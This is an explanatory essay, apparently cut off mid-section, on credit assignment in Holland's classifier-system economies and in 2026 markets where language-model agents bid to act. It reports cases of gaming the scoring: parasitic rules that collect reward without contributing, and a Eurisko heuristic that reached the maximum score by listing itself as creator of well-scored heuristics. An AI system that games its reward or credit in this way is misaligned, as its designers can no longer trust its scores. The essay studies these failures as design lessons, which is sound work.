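# What went wrong with classifier-system economies and what it predicts for language-model agents that bid for the right to act

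## How did a classifier system work as an economy?

A classifier system is a learning program made up of many if-then rules that compete to act, and it selects among them by how well they do. John Holland of the University of Michigan developed the idea in the 1970s. He also invented the genetic algorithm, a search method that breeds new candidate solutions from good ones. In the version that became standard, the rules form a small economy. Each rule has an account, called its strength, which rises by what the rule receives and falls by what it pays. Rules bid part of their strength for the right to act, and the winner pays its bid to whichever rule acted just before. This payment scheme is called the bucket brigade, after the lines of firefighters who pass water from hand to hand.

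These economies had recurrent faults that matter again because in 2026 researchers rebuilt the same kind of market with language-model agents as the bidders. Most of the trouble came from how the accounts worked, so they need careful explanation.

### Learning from rare and late rewards

Holland wanted a program that could learn by trial and error even when feedback was rare and came long after the actions that led to it. Grefenstette (1988), in *Credit Assignment in Rule Discovery Systems Based on Genetic Algorithms*, gives the example of chess, where the move just before checkmate is usually not the one that lost the game, and it is hard to tell which earlier move did. The problem of deciding how much each earlier step contributed to a later reward is called credit assignment.

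Holland and Judith Reitman published the first working classifier system, Cognitive System Level 1 (CS-1), in 1978. *A Brief History of Learning Classifier Systems* (Bull, 2014) describes how it ran. CS-1 kept an ordered list of every rule that had acted since the last reward. When a reward came, it adjusted each listed rule's prediction of what the rule would earn, and made heavy cuts to predictions that had been too high. CS-1 learned a maze with seven locations, two possible actions and two kinds of reward, and then learned a larger maze faster than an untrained copy did. But its genetic algorithm tended to fill the whole population with one very general rule, and CS-1 coped only because it bred the rules for each action separately.

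In 1980 Holland replaced the list with the bucket brigade. A program that assigns credit at the end of an episode has to remember the whole episode, and its designer has to decide where episodes begin and end. Grefenstette also points out that a rule in such a scheme gets no credit for contributing to any reward after the next one. The bucket brigade only has to keep track of which rule acted last. Each rule pays the one that acted just before it, and over many repetitions the reward reaches the earlier rules that helped bring it about.

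CS-1 had penalised a rule for predicting badly, but under the new design only a rule's average earnings counted. Bull calls this, with hindsight, perhaps the most significant change between the two systems, and Stewart Wilson's later accuracy-based systems reversed it.

### One cycle of the machine

*Adaptive computing system capable of learning and discovery*, a patent that Holland filed with Arthur Burks in 1984, gives the fullest first-hand account of the bookkeeping. The program it describes holds a list of messages, each a string of ones and zeros of fixed length. Some messages describe the outside world, and others pass information between rules. Each rule has a condition and an action. The condition is a string of the same length as a message, with a 1, a 0 or a # in each position, where # matches either digit. The condition 1## matches four messages (100, 101, 110 and 111), while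 1#1 matches only two. A rule's specificity is the number of positions that its condition fixes.

In every cycle the program compares all the rules with all the messages. Each rule whose condition matches proposes a new message, and there are usually more proposals than the list has room for. So the rules bid:

bid = strength × specificity × constant

The constant only scales the bids. The formula includes strength because a rule that has earned well is more likely to be useful again. It includes specificity because a rule that fixes more features applies to a narrower set of situations, so its action should suit them better.

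Holland and Burks first had the program take the highest bids until the list was full. Their second patent replaced this with a lottery weighted by the bids, so that weaker rules would sometimes be tried, and most later versions also used a lottery. The winning messages go on the new list. Some control the machine's outputs, such as a command to move, and the rest are kept for the next cycle.

Each winner then pays its bid to the rule that posted the message it responded to. If a winner needed several messages, the rules that posted them split the payment equally. In the standard design, as Bull summarises it, all the winners of the previous step share the current winners' bids, whether or not any rule used their messages. This second arrangement is closer to the definition given above, under which whoever acts now pays whoever acted just before.

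This trade creates no strength, because each payment only moves it from one rule to another. Economists would call this conservation of money, and Eric Baum's later economies applied it much more strictly. New strength enters from outside, as a reward when the program reaches a goal. In the first patent, every rule active at that moment receives the full payoff. Published versions differ on which rules are rewarded. Bull found that in one paper Holland rewarded all the rules with posted messages, and a year later only the rule behind the final output.

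Rules also have to be taxed, because a rule that never matches anything never bids and would otherwise keep its starting strength forever. Holland and Burks proposed three taxes in *Method of controlling a classifier system*: one on every rule (later writers called this rent), one on every rule that bids, and one on every rule that wins. The taxes go to a treasury, which also supplies the rewards, and the program keeps the total amount of strength constant.

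### A payment between two rules

The first patent includes a small hand-written program for a robot that finds an object, turns towards it, drives up to it and stops. Two of the program's nine rules are enough to show how a payment works. When an object of the right kind appears left of centre, a detecting rule posts message 4. A turning rule, whose condition matches only message 4, then turns the robot's field of vision 15 degrees to the left.

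The patent gives the rules but not their strengths, so this example uses a strength of 60 for the detecting rule, 100 for the turning rule, and a constant of 0.005. Messages in this program have 16 positions and the turning rule fixes all of them, so it bids 100 × 16 × 0.005, or 8. Another rule, which responds to any of messages 4 to 7, fixes only 14 positions, so with the same strength it would bid 7. If the new list has one free place and the highest bidder takes it, the turning rule gets to act.

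The turning rule pays its bid of 8 to the detecting rule. The turning rule now holds 92 and the detecting rule 68, so their total is still 160. The detecting rule earned this 8 without receiving a reward, because it set up a situation in which another rule bid. To recover the 8, the turning rule needs a bid from a rule that follows it or a share of the terminal reward.

### Where strength comes to rest

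For a single rule, each turn at acting changes the account like this:

S becomes S − kS + income

Here S is the rule's strength before the turn, and k, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that strength the rule bids, so it pays kS. In Holland's formula, k is specificity times the constant, so for the turning rule k is 16 × 0.005 = 0.08. Income is what the rule receives for that turn, from the next rule or from outside.

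Grefenstette works with a simplified model in which k is the same for every rule, and one of his examples shows how the account moves. A rule starts with a strength of 100, k is 0.1, and each turn brings in 50. The first turn takes away 10 and adds 50, which leaves 140. The second takes away 14 and adds 50, which leaves 176. As the strength rises so does the bid, and the gains shrink. They stop when the rule pays out exactly what it takes in:

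kS = income, and so S = income ÷ k

With these numbers, that happens at a strength of 500 and a bid of 50. A rule's strength moves toward this resting point because a weaker rule earns more than it bids and a stronger one earns less. Each turn closes a tenth of the remaining gap, so a gap of 400 shrinks to 360 and then to 324. After 22 turns, about nine-tenths of the original gap is gone.

Once a rule's strength stops changing, the rule bids exactly what it earns. This made the bucket brigade look like a sound design, because the bid becomes an estimate of what the right to act is worth. When income varies, strength follows a weighted average of past receipts in which recent ones count for more. *Subjective Expectations in Learning Classifier Systems* (Smith, 2008) rebuilds the theory with the tools of economics and reaches the same result, finding that the steady bid of an ordinary rule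 that is indifferent to risk equals its expected average return. *Emergent Behaviors of Classifier Systems* (Forrest and Miller, 1989) describes the steady strength as a reflection of a rule's "profit". The paper is right to put the word in quotation marks, because steady strength reflects the size of a rule's income, and the rule's bids have risen to match that income, leaving no profit.

The argument extends to a chain, a sequence of rules in which each prepares the state for the next and only the last gets a reward from outside. At equilibrium, the last rule bids an amount equal to its reward. That bid is the only income of the rule before it, which must therefore bid the same amount, and so on back to the start. Grefenstette proves that if all the rules in a chain have the same k, they end up with equal strength. An early rule that only prepares the state is then as strong as the one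 that collects the reward, as Holland intended. How long the credit takes to reach the early rules is a separate question. Grefenstette also says that real systems are unlikely to reach this equilibrium, since rewards vary and one rule may belong to several chains.

The advantage that specificity should give a rule in the auction can disappear once strengths settle. Suppose two rules each earn 8 a turn and the constant is again 0.005. A rule that fixes 16 positions has a k of 0.08 and settles at a strength of 100, while one that fixes 8 positions has a k of 0.04 and settles at 200. Both then bid 8, and the more specific rule has half the strength of the other. Experiments were consistent with this. In *Bid Competition and Specificity Reconsidered*, Wilson concluded that specificity should not affect the amount deducted from a rule's strength, though he used a simplified system and warned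 that the standard one might behave differently.

Even accurate strengths do not guarantee good choices. QuantEcon's *Genetic Algorithms and Classifier Systems*, a lecture for economists, simulates the smallest possible case, a design by Brian Arthur and Carl Simon with two rules that each pull a different arm of a slot machine. A rule's strength is its average payoff so far, and the program picks each rule with probability proportional to its strength. With average payoffs of 3 and 1, the program settled at choosing the better arm 75% of the time. The lecture concludes that a classifier system is only as good as its strength accounting. That seems right in general, but in this case the averages are correct, and the loss comes from picking rules in proportion to strength instead of always picking the stronger one.

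### Strength as fitness

The bucket brigade can only rank the rules that a program already has. New rules come from the genetic algorithm, which uses the same strength scores to decide which rules to breed from and which to delete. Holland and Burks suggest a store of 256 rules. At the end of each cycle, the program takes the four strongest as parents and replaces the four weakest with new rules. It makes most new rules by crossover, which cuts two parents at the same random position and joins the front of one to the back of the other. Occasionally it also copies a strong rule with one character changed at random. The parents stay in the store.

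Strength therefore affects both which rules act now and what kind of rule the program will contain later. If strength measures usefulness, breeding from strong rules works well, since variants of good rules are a sensible place to look for better ones. If it doesn't, the mistake spreads. For example, if a rule with a k of 0.1 receives an extra 5 a turn for which it does nothing, the resting-point formula shows that its strength settles 50 higher than it should. That may be enough to make it a parent. Its offspring then inherit much of its condition and action, and with them the behaviour that collected the unearned 5, so correcting the accounts on the next turn is no longer enough to fix the error. Meanwhile, a useful rule that has received less than it earned may be among the four that the program overwrites.

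Timing makes the problem worse, because the schedule in the patent leaves no interval for strengths to settle before new rules are made. In the system Forrest and Miller describe, the genetic algorithm starts once strengths have settled at an accurate measure of usefulness. At four new rules a cycle, the patent's program writes enough rules to fill the store in 64 cycles, while a rule that acts in only one cycle out of ten needs about 220 cycles to get the 22 turns in Grefenstette's example.

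### The verdict of 1989

Holland hoped for much more than rules that respond to a situation with a single action. He expected long chains of rules, in which internal messages carry a line of reasoning over many steps, and default hierarchies, in which a general rule covers most cases and more specific rules override it in the exceptions. The second patent describes classifier systems as especially suited to evolving these hierarchies, with the bucket brigade used to choose between a default rule and its exceptions.

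In 1989 Wilson and David Goldberg reviewed a decade of work and reported that the hoped-for chains and hierarchies were hard to obtain. Bull later cites their review for the statement that numerous modifications had failed to produce the behaviour Holland envisaged, after which interest waned. Smith also refers readers to it for the same two weaknesses and calls them severe.

Other researchers reported similar problems in those years. In Wilson's experiments, bidding neither improved performance nor encouraged default hierarchies, although hierarchies did form under a somewhat different algorithm. Forrest and Miller knew of no learning classifier system that demonstrably handled high-level symbols outside the most artificial settings, and they found little solid understanding of why some designs worked and others did not. The difficulty was getting the economy to find a working set of rules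 and keep it. The rule language was hardly the cause, since it can express any finite automaton, and the robot program shows that a person can write a working set of rules in it by hand.

Four faults account for most of the disappointment with classifier systems. Parasitic rules gained strength without improving the system's overall result, or while harming it. Bids stopped reflecting what the actions were worth. Long chains of rules failed to form or broke down after forming. Strong overgeneral rules, which were right and well rewarded in some states but wrong in others, displaced the exceptions that should have corrected them.

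## How do language-model agents bid for the right to act?

The markets that researchers built in 2026 keep the bucket brigade, but the bidder is a language model instead of a classifier rule that matches strings of digits. The model reads the state of a task, such as a half-finished proof or a set of search results, and follows a prompt that specifies when to step in and what to do.

Two designs supply most of the evidence, and they differ mainly in where the bids come from. In *Economy of Minds* (June 2026), Qi, Su and colleagues give each agent a fixed bid and improve the market by replacing agents. In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (October 2026), Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues keep the same agents and train them to bid better.

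### Prompts with fixed prices

In Economy of Minds, an agent consists of a wake-up prompt, an action prompt, a bid and a wealth balance. All agents run on the same language model, whose weights never change, so they differ only in their prompts, bids and wealth. The design generalises Eric Baum's economies of the 1990s by replacing their hand-specified conditions and fixed moves with prompts.

At each step, the program shows the model the current state and each agent's wake-up prompt, and the model answers yes or no for each agent. The highest bidder among the agents that get a yes wins. Its action prompt then produces the next move, such as a line of algebra or a call to a search tool. The winner pays its whole bid to the agent that acted before it. The first winner in a task has no predecessor, so it pays "the house", which takes the money out of circulation. When the task ends, the last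 agent to act collects the terminal reward.

Suppose a planner bids 2, a solver bids 5, an answering agent bids 8, and a correct answer earns a reward of 10. The planner pays the house 2, the solver pays the planner 5, and the answering agent pays the solver 8 and collects the 10. Their profits are 3, 3 and 2, which add up to the reward minus the 2 paid to the house. If the answer is wrong, the answering agent loses 8, while the planner and the solver still make 3 each.

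The one exception is when an agent runs out of money during a training task. The program then deletes that agent, resets the other agents' accounts to their balances before the task, and runs the task again.

An agent bids the same amount in every state in which it wakes, however rich it is. Unlike a classifier rule's strength, its wealth affects only whether it survives and whether the program copies it. The wake-up prompts alone must therefore match agents to states. If the answering agent in the example woke at the start of a task, its bid of 8 would win and the task would end before any agent had solved anything. Some experiments also imposed an order by hand. In the scientific tasks, agents with the same role could not act twice in a row, and in a programming task only agents whose role was to submit the result could bid near the end.

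The population changes between tasks. Agents periodically pay rent, and those that run out of wealth leave. To replace them, the program has the language model either write a variation on the richest agent's prompts, which Qi and colleagues call exploitation, or repair the prompts of a bankrupt or very poor agent, which they call exploration. In the programming task, an evaluating agent had wasted expensive evaluation calls on programs whose scores had not changed, so the repaired prompt told it to run cheap checks first. In the scientific tasks, one line of agents went from four instructions to eight over five generations and took over checks that separate verifiers used to make.

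The first time a new agent becomes eligible to bid, the program sets its bid to the highest among its eligible rivals plus a small random premium. That bid never changes. The new agent is therefore certain to win its first auction, so the system tries every new agent at least once.

Although each agent's bid is fixed, bids across the population can come to reflect value as new agents enter and others go bankrupt. In the example, the solver pays 5 for a turn that earns it 8. A variant of the solver could enter at 5.1, take over its turns and still make 2.9 each time. Further variants can enter with higher bids until the bid gets close to 8, and an agent that pays more than 8 loses money on every turn until it goes bankrupt. Qi and colleagues prove that the highest surviving bid ends up within one premium of what the best available agent would earn. The proof assumes that the same state keeps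 recurring, that payoffs there do not drift, and that near-best newcomers keep having a chance to appear. These assumptions are strong for a population whose members keep changing, since one agent's payoff is the next agent's bid. Qi and colleagues also chose fixed bids because they worked better than the alternatives they tried, including bids written by the language model and bids proportional to wealth.

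For testing, the program freezes the population. Agents still bid, and the highest bid still decides who acts, but nobody pays anybody.

### What Economy of Minds scored

Qi and colleagues ran the economy on five kinds of task, each time starting with agents that could do only part of the job. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the starting agents were planners, executors and verifiers that could write only 64 to 256 tokens (word fragments) per turn. With Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, accuracy rose from 15.9% to 57.0% after training on 100 problems. The same model's official score is 51.9% when it runs as a single agent that can do the whole job without these token limits.

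The 57.0% comes from the best run. The mean over runs was 43.9%, eight points below the complete agent's 51.9%. Qi and colleagues also took the 51.9% from published results for the model instead of measuring it in their own set-up, so the comparison is loose. The economy did improve its own weak agents, since even the mean is 28 points above where they started, but the claim that it beats a complete agent on MATH depends on picking the best run. With a second model, Gemma-2-9B, the economy scored 45.1% against an official score of 44.3%.

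The finance experiment used 30 questions about company filings for training and 20 for testing, so each test question was worth five percentage points. Each agent in the market could use only one of four tools. In the headline run, the market's score rose from 45% to 60%, while a single agent with all four tools scored 45% and a group of agents that debated scored 50%. Adding an agent with all four tools to the market did not drive out the specialists.

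This experiment also has the most useful ablations, runs in which the researchers removed one part of the system at a time:

| Version of the finance economy | Mean | Best |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 52.5% | 65.0% |
| Without auctions | 48.0% | 58.5% |
| Without exploitation | 33.5% | 60.0% |
| Without exploration | 26.0% | 40.0% |

Removing the auctions lowered the average score by 4.5 points, which is less than one question out of 20. Removing the repair of failed agents lowered it by 26.5 points. The version that could only copy rich agents and the version that could only repair poor ones both averaged less than the 45% at which the headline run began, so training with half of the procedure seems to have done harm. These results suggest that rewriting prompts mattered a lot and the auction mattered rather little, but a test set of 20 questions is too small to be sure.

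The scientific research test also had 20 questions. The economy averaged 8.5% and reached 20.0%, or four questions, at its best. GEA, a system in which complete agents evolve by sharing experience, averaged 1.8% and reached 5.0% with the same model. The economy's lead was therefore only about one question on average and three questions at best.

The other two tasks avoided the problem of small test sets because each was scored by a quantity to minimise. One was to fit the 24 layers of a neural network onto a chip while keeping the product of energy and delay low. The economy averaged 39.3, against 43.1 for a complete agent with the same model and 80.2 for DOSA, a specialised optimiser that uses no language model. In the other task, Cloudcast, agents rewrote a program that plans data transfers between cloud providers. The cost averaged $673 over three attempts, and the best was $657. OpenEvolve,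 an evolutionary coding agent, reached $930 with ten times as many iterations. Cloudcast is the strongest result for Economy of Minds because its average, as well as its best attempt, beat OpenEvolve by a wide margin.

### A theorem that needs twins

Sequential auctions derive from a different paper, *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (2020), in which Chang, Kaushik and colleagues asked when a market of selfish bidders would make the same decisions as a single optimal planner. Each agent had one fixed action and a small neural network that learned what to bid for the right to perform it.

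For such a market to work, each agent should bid the expected total reward if it acts now and the group acts as well as possible afterwards. In reinforcement learning, this is called the optimal Q-value. If every agent bids it, the highest bid always belongs to the best action. Baum noticed this in 1996, but according to Chang and colleagues, nobody had proved that the bidding schemes of the time optimised the whole system's result.

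In a first-price auction, a selfish agent will bid less than the turn is worth to it, because bidding the full value would leave it no profit. Chang and colleagues therefore used a second-price (Vickrey) auction, in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. The winner's own bid doesn't affect what it pays, so an agent does best by bidding exactly what the turn is worth to it.

When such auctions are linked in a chain, the previous actor can receive more than the winner pays. If the two highest bids are 10 and 6, the previous actor receives 10 but the winner pays only 6, so the other 4 must come from elsewhere. Worse, the winner could bid 100 and still pay 6, and the previous actor would then learn that the state it produced is worth 100. Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble.

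The solution was to give every agent at least one clone that performs the same action. Two identical agents value a state equally, so the top two bids are equal and the winner pays what it bid. In such a market, it is provably a Nash equilibrium for all agents to bid their optimal Q-values, meaning no agent could gain by changing its own bid alone. Money is then also conserved.

This guarantee is limited because a market can have several equilibria. Chang and colleagues give an example in which one agent values a turn at 1 and another values it at 2. If the first bids 100 and the second bids 0, the worse agent wins. Neither has a reason to change its bid, because the winner pays nothing and the other would have to pay 100 for a turn it values at 2. Chang and colleagues argue that clones help here too, by putting pressure on an agent that bids too high or too low. In their small simulated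 environments, groups with clones settled on better behaviour than groups without them. None of these experiments involved language models.

### Buying a task and selling it on

Gemp and colleagues object to the clones because an agent that faces an exact copy of itself pays its full valuation and makes no profit, so its owner has no reason to enter the market. An owner also wouldn't choose to create a competitor to its own agent. Gemp and colleagues replace the clones with near-substitutes, agents that can do the same job but have different costs, prompts or access to data.

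In their market an agent buys the current state of a task, changes it, and sells the result to the next agent. The state is simply text, such as a question with the evidence found so far. The profit on one turn is

U = r + P_in − P_out

P_out is what the agent paid for the state, and P_in is what the next agent pays for the changed version. The term r is the reward from outside the market. During a task, r is negative because it includes only the cost of running the language model. For the last agent, r also includes the terminal reward, and P_in is zero because no one buys the state after it.

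A frozen language model does the task, and a separate small neural network learns to bid. The network estimates what the state is worth to the agent, which is the expected resale price minus the cost of the turn. It then multiplies the estimate by a factor between 0 and 1 to get the bid, which auction theorists call bid shading. For example, an agent that expects to resell for 60 cents after spending 5 values the state at 55 cents. With a factor of 0.8, it bids 44 cents and makes 11 cents if its forecast is right.

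A designer could also ask the language model for a bid directly. Gemp and colleagues decided against this because off-the-shelf models are poor judges of their own chances of success and token costs, a point for which they cite *MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026). *MarketBench* treats accurate self-pricing as a requirement for market mechanisms.

Of the several ways the bidding network can learn its factor, mirror descent worked best on the retrieval tasks. It lowers the factor after a win and raises it after a loss, with larger steps when the agent is less certain of the state's value. The agent learns its value estimate separately, from what it earned. PPO, a more standard method, adjusts the factor according to how the latest profit compares with a running average. As competition grew and margins shrank, even successful higher bids earned less than the average of earlier profits,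 so agents trained with PPO kept bidding too low.

Gemp and colleagues compared three payment rules in a synthetic translation task and chose the first-price auction, the same rule as in the bucket brigade. Second-price auctions needed subsidies to cover the gap between the top two bids. Under the third rule, the buyer paid the second price and the seller received only that amount, which left earlier agents with too little money. The first-price market failed when a state had only one possible buyer but worked once there were enough competitors.

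An agent that shades its bid too far below its value can lose its turn to a worse agent. Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets*, bound the resulting loss when agents bid once to answer a single prompt. In the worst case, the auction delivers about 63% of the value of the best possible allocation. If a second bidder always values the prompt at half the expected top value or more, the guarantee rises to about 82%. These bounds don't cover a chain, where an agent's shaded bid is also the income of the agent before it.

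The scoring of agents is also less decentralised than the name suggests. In the two retrieval tasks, News Market and HotpotQA, a central language model called the assessor reads the state before each auction and scores every agent from 0 to 10 for how useful it would be next. The bidding networks receive only these scores and an ownership marker, so each one amounts to a table that turns a score into a price. The assessor's prompt for News Market even includes part of the right order, with an instruction to give the agent that writes the final answer a 0 or 1 until the necessary facts are there.

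### What sequential auctions scored

News Market is a set of invented corporate scandals. The facts about each scandal are spread across four separate collections of documents, so answering a question takes several searches. Two agents with different search styles competed to search each collection, and other agents wrote the answer. Each HotpotQA question comes with ten paragraphs and requires combining information from two of them. Ten agents could each read one paragraph, and three more competed to answer. Both tests used ReAct as the baseline, a standard loop in which one model alternates between reasoning and using tools.

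| | News Market success | Cost per task | HotpotQA success | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, Gemini-3.5-flash-lite | 48.4% | 0.035¢ | 84.8% | 0.042¢ |
| One agent, Gemini-3.1-pro-preview | 78.8% | 1.060¢ | 91.2% | 1.677¢ |
| Market of Gemini-3.5-flash-lite agents | 73.4% | 0.102¢ | 85.0% | 0.344¢ |

The market's costs include the assessor. The market did well in News Market, where small models came within about five points of the larger model for a tenth of the price and the agents made a profit on average. The result was less encouraging in HotpotQA, where the market did no better than one small agent and cost about eight times as much. Nearly all of that money went to the assessor, while the trading agents cost only 0.019¢ per task.

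Poor bidding can clearly undo the benefit of the assessor's good ratings. When PPO replaced mirror descent, success fell from 73.4% to 40.0% in News Market and from 85.0% to 58.0% in HotpotQA. The reported comparisons do not include a version in which the highest-rated agent acts without an auction, which would be the natural test of whether the market adds anything to the assessor.

The third task, Omni-MATH, is a set of olympiad-level problems and comes closer to such a test. The market had three agents that wrote solutions, three that checked them, three that revised them, and one that could submit the current answer. The submitting agent bids against the others, so work continues only while another agent outbids it. On held-out problems, the auction got 74.8% right with an average of 0.28 revisions per problem. Always revising twice got 71.8%, and a prompted controller that decided when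 to revise got 72.6% with an average of 0.24 revisions. The auction's lead of about two points over the controller is statistically significant but small, and this market also relied on an assessor to score the candidate solutions.

### Bids as shares of the reward

A third design, which shares some authors with Economy of Minds, appeared in October 2026. In *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026) let the language model state its own bid, and they train the model itself both to act and to bid. Their agents have no wealth. A bid is a fraction between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the eventual reward the winner passes back to the agent before it.

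Suppose three agents act in turn with bids of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, and the task ends with a reward of 10. The last agent passes back the fraction it bid, which is 6, and keeps 4. The middle agent passes back half of that 6 and keeps 3. The first agent keeps 2.4, and the program discards the remaining 0.6. Each agent is trained on the amount it keeps. Unlike in Economy of Minds, an early agent gets nothing if the task fails.

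The program trains bids differently. When two agents wanted the same turn, it returns to that state, lets the runner-up act instead, and plays the task to its end. It then trains the original winner towards whichever bid led to more reward for the whole group. An agent trained this way should learn to step aside when another would do better, even if it loses credit by doing so. Neither Holland's system nor the sequential auctions give a bidder this incentive to give up a profitable turn.

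On new tasks after training, these groups of three agents roughly doubled the scores of a single model trained with reinforcement learning. They earned a reward of 41.5 against 20.3 in a crafting task in the game Minecraft, and answered 21.0% of 50 research questions against 9.0%. The auction clearly mattered here, because with the trained ways of acting held fixed, choosing the actor by bids earned 41.5 in the crafting task, while the best of three other coordination methods earned 25.4. The effect is much larger than in the finance ablation of Economy of Minds, perhaps because Xu and colleagues train the bids specifically for choosing the actor.

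### Auctions without resale

Other recent systems hold auctions but have no bucket brigade. In Zhou, Leonardis and Feng (2026), in *Agora*, a planner first splits a question into parts. The program then gives each part to the agent with the highest score:

score = confidence^γ − β × cost

Confidence is the agent's own estimate of its chance of success, corrected for language models' overconfidence. The exponent γ, between 0 and 1, makes small differences near certainty matter less, and β sets the weight of cost. Nobody pays for a part or resells it, so agents in Agora pass no credit backwards and build up no wealth. Agora scored 71.9% on a sample of MMLU-Pro, a broad exam-style benchmark, against 68.1% for the stronger of its two models alone. On the scientific programming problems in SciCode, the corresponding scores were 44.4% and 44.2%.

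*Markets, Not Planners* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a system more like construction contracting. As Gemp and colleagues describe it, agents compete to offer the lowest price for a job, and the winner can subcontract parts of it. The agents estimate only their own costs, and one central model estimates what the work is worth. Trivedi and colleagues group the system with designs in which honest bidding is the best strategy. Because payment follows the contracts, the faults of the bucket brigade apply much less directly to this system and to Agora.

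The table compares the new designs with Holland's. Its entries come from each system's rules, except for the bankruptcies under sequential auctions, which Gemp and colleagues observed in their translation task.

| System | Who sets the bid | Who is paid | Who may enter | Who is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier system, Holland and Burks | A formula based on strength and specificity | The rule whose message the winner used; active rules share in the outside reward | Offspring of the strongest rules | The weakest rules |
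| Economy of Minds, Qi and colleagues | The program, once, just above the highest rival | The previous actor; the last actor gets the terminal reward | Rewritten versions of rich or failing agents | Agents that run out of wealth |
| Sequential auctions, Gemp and colleagues | Each agent's trained bidding network | The agent that sold the state; the last actor gets the terminal reward | Agents that the designers register | Nobody on a schedule; agents that could not cover their costs went bankrupt |
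| Trained swarms, Xu and colleagues | The language model, after training | Nobody in money; the previous actor gets a share of the training credit | Agents that the designers choose | Nobody |
| Agora, Zhou and colleagues | A central formula based on corrected confidence and cost | Nobody | Agents that the designers choose | Nobody |

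## How could a rule earn money without helping?

In Holland's economy, neither the bids of later rules nor the outside reward measured what a rule had contributed. A parasitic rule could therefore make money even when the bookkeeping worked as designed. It could take a share of a reward that other rules had produced, earn enough in one state to make up for its mistakes in another, or act only in states where almost any rule would do well.

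### Paying every rule that is present

Several rules are often active when a classifier system reaches its goal. Many versions pay them all, because the program has no record of which ones mattered. Suppose the reward is 100 and three rules are active. One steers the robot, one stops it in time, and one posts a message that no other rule ever reads. An equal split gives each rule 33.3, including the one that didn't help.

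If each rule bids a tenth of its strength and acts only at such moments, all three settle at a strength of 333. Without the useless rule, the other two would get 50 each and settle at 500. The useless rule therefore lowers the strength of each by a third, and the genetic algorithm is as likely to breed from it as from them. If two copies of it were added, the five rules would get 20 each, and the three useless ones would collect 60 of the 100. Under Holland and Burks's first patent, which pays the full reward to every active rule, the useless rule takes nothing from the others but still ends up as strong as they are.

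The extra rule profits even if it does damage. Suppose its message pushes a useful one off the list, so the robot stops short and the reward drops from 100 to 60. Each rule now gets 20, so the extra rule earns 20 more than it would have by staying inactive, even though it reduced the total reward by 40. Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, describe this as a tragedy of the commons, in which each herder gains by adding an animal to a shared pasture while the damage falls on everyone. They blame the lack of clear ownership of the reward. In their own economies, only one agent at a time owns the world and can collect reward from it.

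Bull points out that sharing should, in principle, help the genetic algorithm keep several useful rules at once, because each new copy of a rule reduces what the existing copies earn. Holland's first system, CS-1, had no such mechanism.

Wilson's "zeroth-level" classifier system, ZCS (1994), kept the sharing but restricted who could take part. As Cliff and Ross (1995) describe in *Adding Temporary Memory to ZCS*, the program groups the matching rules by the action they recommend and chooses one group by a lottery weighted by total strength. Only the rules in that group split the reward, so a rule can't earn just by being active. Matching rules that recommended something else pay a small tax. But a redundant rule that always recommends the same action as stronger rules still gets a full share.

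Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat developed around 1980, had a more blatant case of unearned credit. It searched for useful rules of thumb, or heuristics, and gave each one a score for "interestingness" that determined how much computing time it received. It was not a classifier system and held no auctions. Some heuristics created and judged others, and these judges could also modify one another. Miller and Drexler (1988) report in *Comparative Ecology* that one of them reached the maximum score just by listing itself as a creator of whatever heuristics had scored well.

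Both Eurisko and the shared-reward systems gave credit to whatever was on a list, but a classifier rule had to be active to get onto the list, while the Eurisko heuristic could write its own entry. Lenat limited the problem by tuning the heuristics by hand and moving some of those that assign scores to a protected level that the others could not change. Miller and Drexler object that this works only if every scoring heuristic is protected, and then a large part of the program can no longer improve.

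### Right in one state and wrong in another

A rule can also get rich without any sharing. For example, a general rule might recommend the same action in two equally common states. The action is right in state A, where it earns 1,000, and wrong in state B, where it earns nothing, so the rule averages 500 a turn. Another rule covers only state B, where it recommends the right action and earns 100.

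If both rules bid a tenth of their strength, the general rule settles near a strength of 5,000 and bids about 500. The correct rule cannot sustain a bid above 100, so the general rule always wins in B, and the system earns 0 there instead of 100. The general rule's strength stays level because it gains about 500 on each turn in A and loses about 500 on each turn in B.

If p is the share of such a rule's turns that fall in state A, the rule earns an average of 1,000p per turn, which is more than 100 whenever p is above 0.1. It could act wrongly in almost nine turns out of ten and still outbid the correct rule.

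This is a strong overgeneral rule. Kovacs, in *Towards a Theory of Strong Overgeneral Classifiers*, calls these rules the Achilles' heel of traditional classifier systems and shows that whether they arise depends on the reward function. If every right action earned 1,000 and every wrong one earned nothing, the general rule would still average 500, but the correct rule in B would bid 1,000 and win. A rule that is sometimes wrong can match one that is always right only if some right actions earn more than others. Kovacs calls such a reward function "biased".

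In a one-step task, a designer can avoid the problem by paying the same for every right answer. *Strength or Accuracy?* shows that this doesn't work in multi-step tasks because, except in trivial cases, the right actions differ in value, even if the only outside payment is a fixed reward at the end.

The standard settings of ZCS show how large the differences can be. The program controls a simulated animal on a grid, pays 1,000 when the animal reaches food, and multiplies the value by 0.71 for each step of delay. The right move is therefore worth 1,000 next to the food, 710 from two steps away, 504 from three and 358 from four. Suppose a rule moves correctly next to the food, but from four steps away it walks into an obstacle and stays where it is. The wasted turn is worth 0.71 × 358, or 254. If the two positions are equally common, the rule averages 627, far more than the 358 that the right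 move is worth at the distant position. (These figures ignore the splitting of payments among rules that agree.)

Removing the discount would make the values equal, but a wasted step would then be worth as much as a useful one. Wilson had already encountered this problem in a 1985 system. Bull recounts that nothing in that system favoured the quickest route, so Wilson had to add an estimate of the distance to the reward.

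Cliff and Ross may have seen the consequences of rules earning money without helping. They built the first independent reconstruction of ZCS and matched Wilson's results in two small grid worlds. In worlds that needed longer sequences of moves, the system became less stable, and its performance sometimes collapsed suddenly. They blamed overgeneral rules that called for conflicting actions, together with a mechanism that created new rules too quickly. They measured the instability, but how much of it came from the overgeneral rules is less certain because the two causes acted together.

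Competition can sometimes fix this problem. A specialist that covers only state A and earns 1,000 there can afford to bid up to 1,000. If it takes over A, the general rule earns nothing and loses a tenth of its strength on every turn in B. After 16 such turns, the general rule's strength falls from 5,000 to below the correct rule's 1,000. But if the highest bid always wins, a specialist that starts out bidding less than 500 never gets to act, so it never earns the strength to bid more. A lottery would give the specialist some turns, but would also leave the general rule some of its income from A.

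### Acting only where the money is

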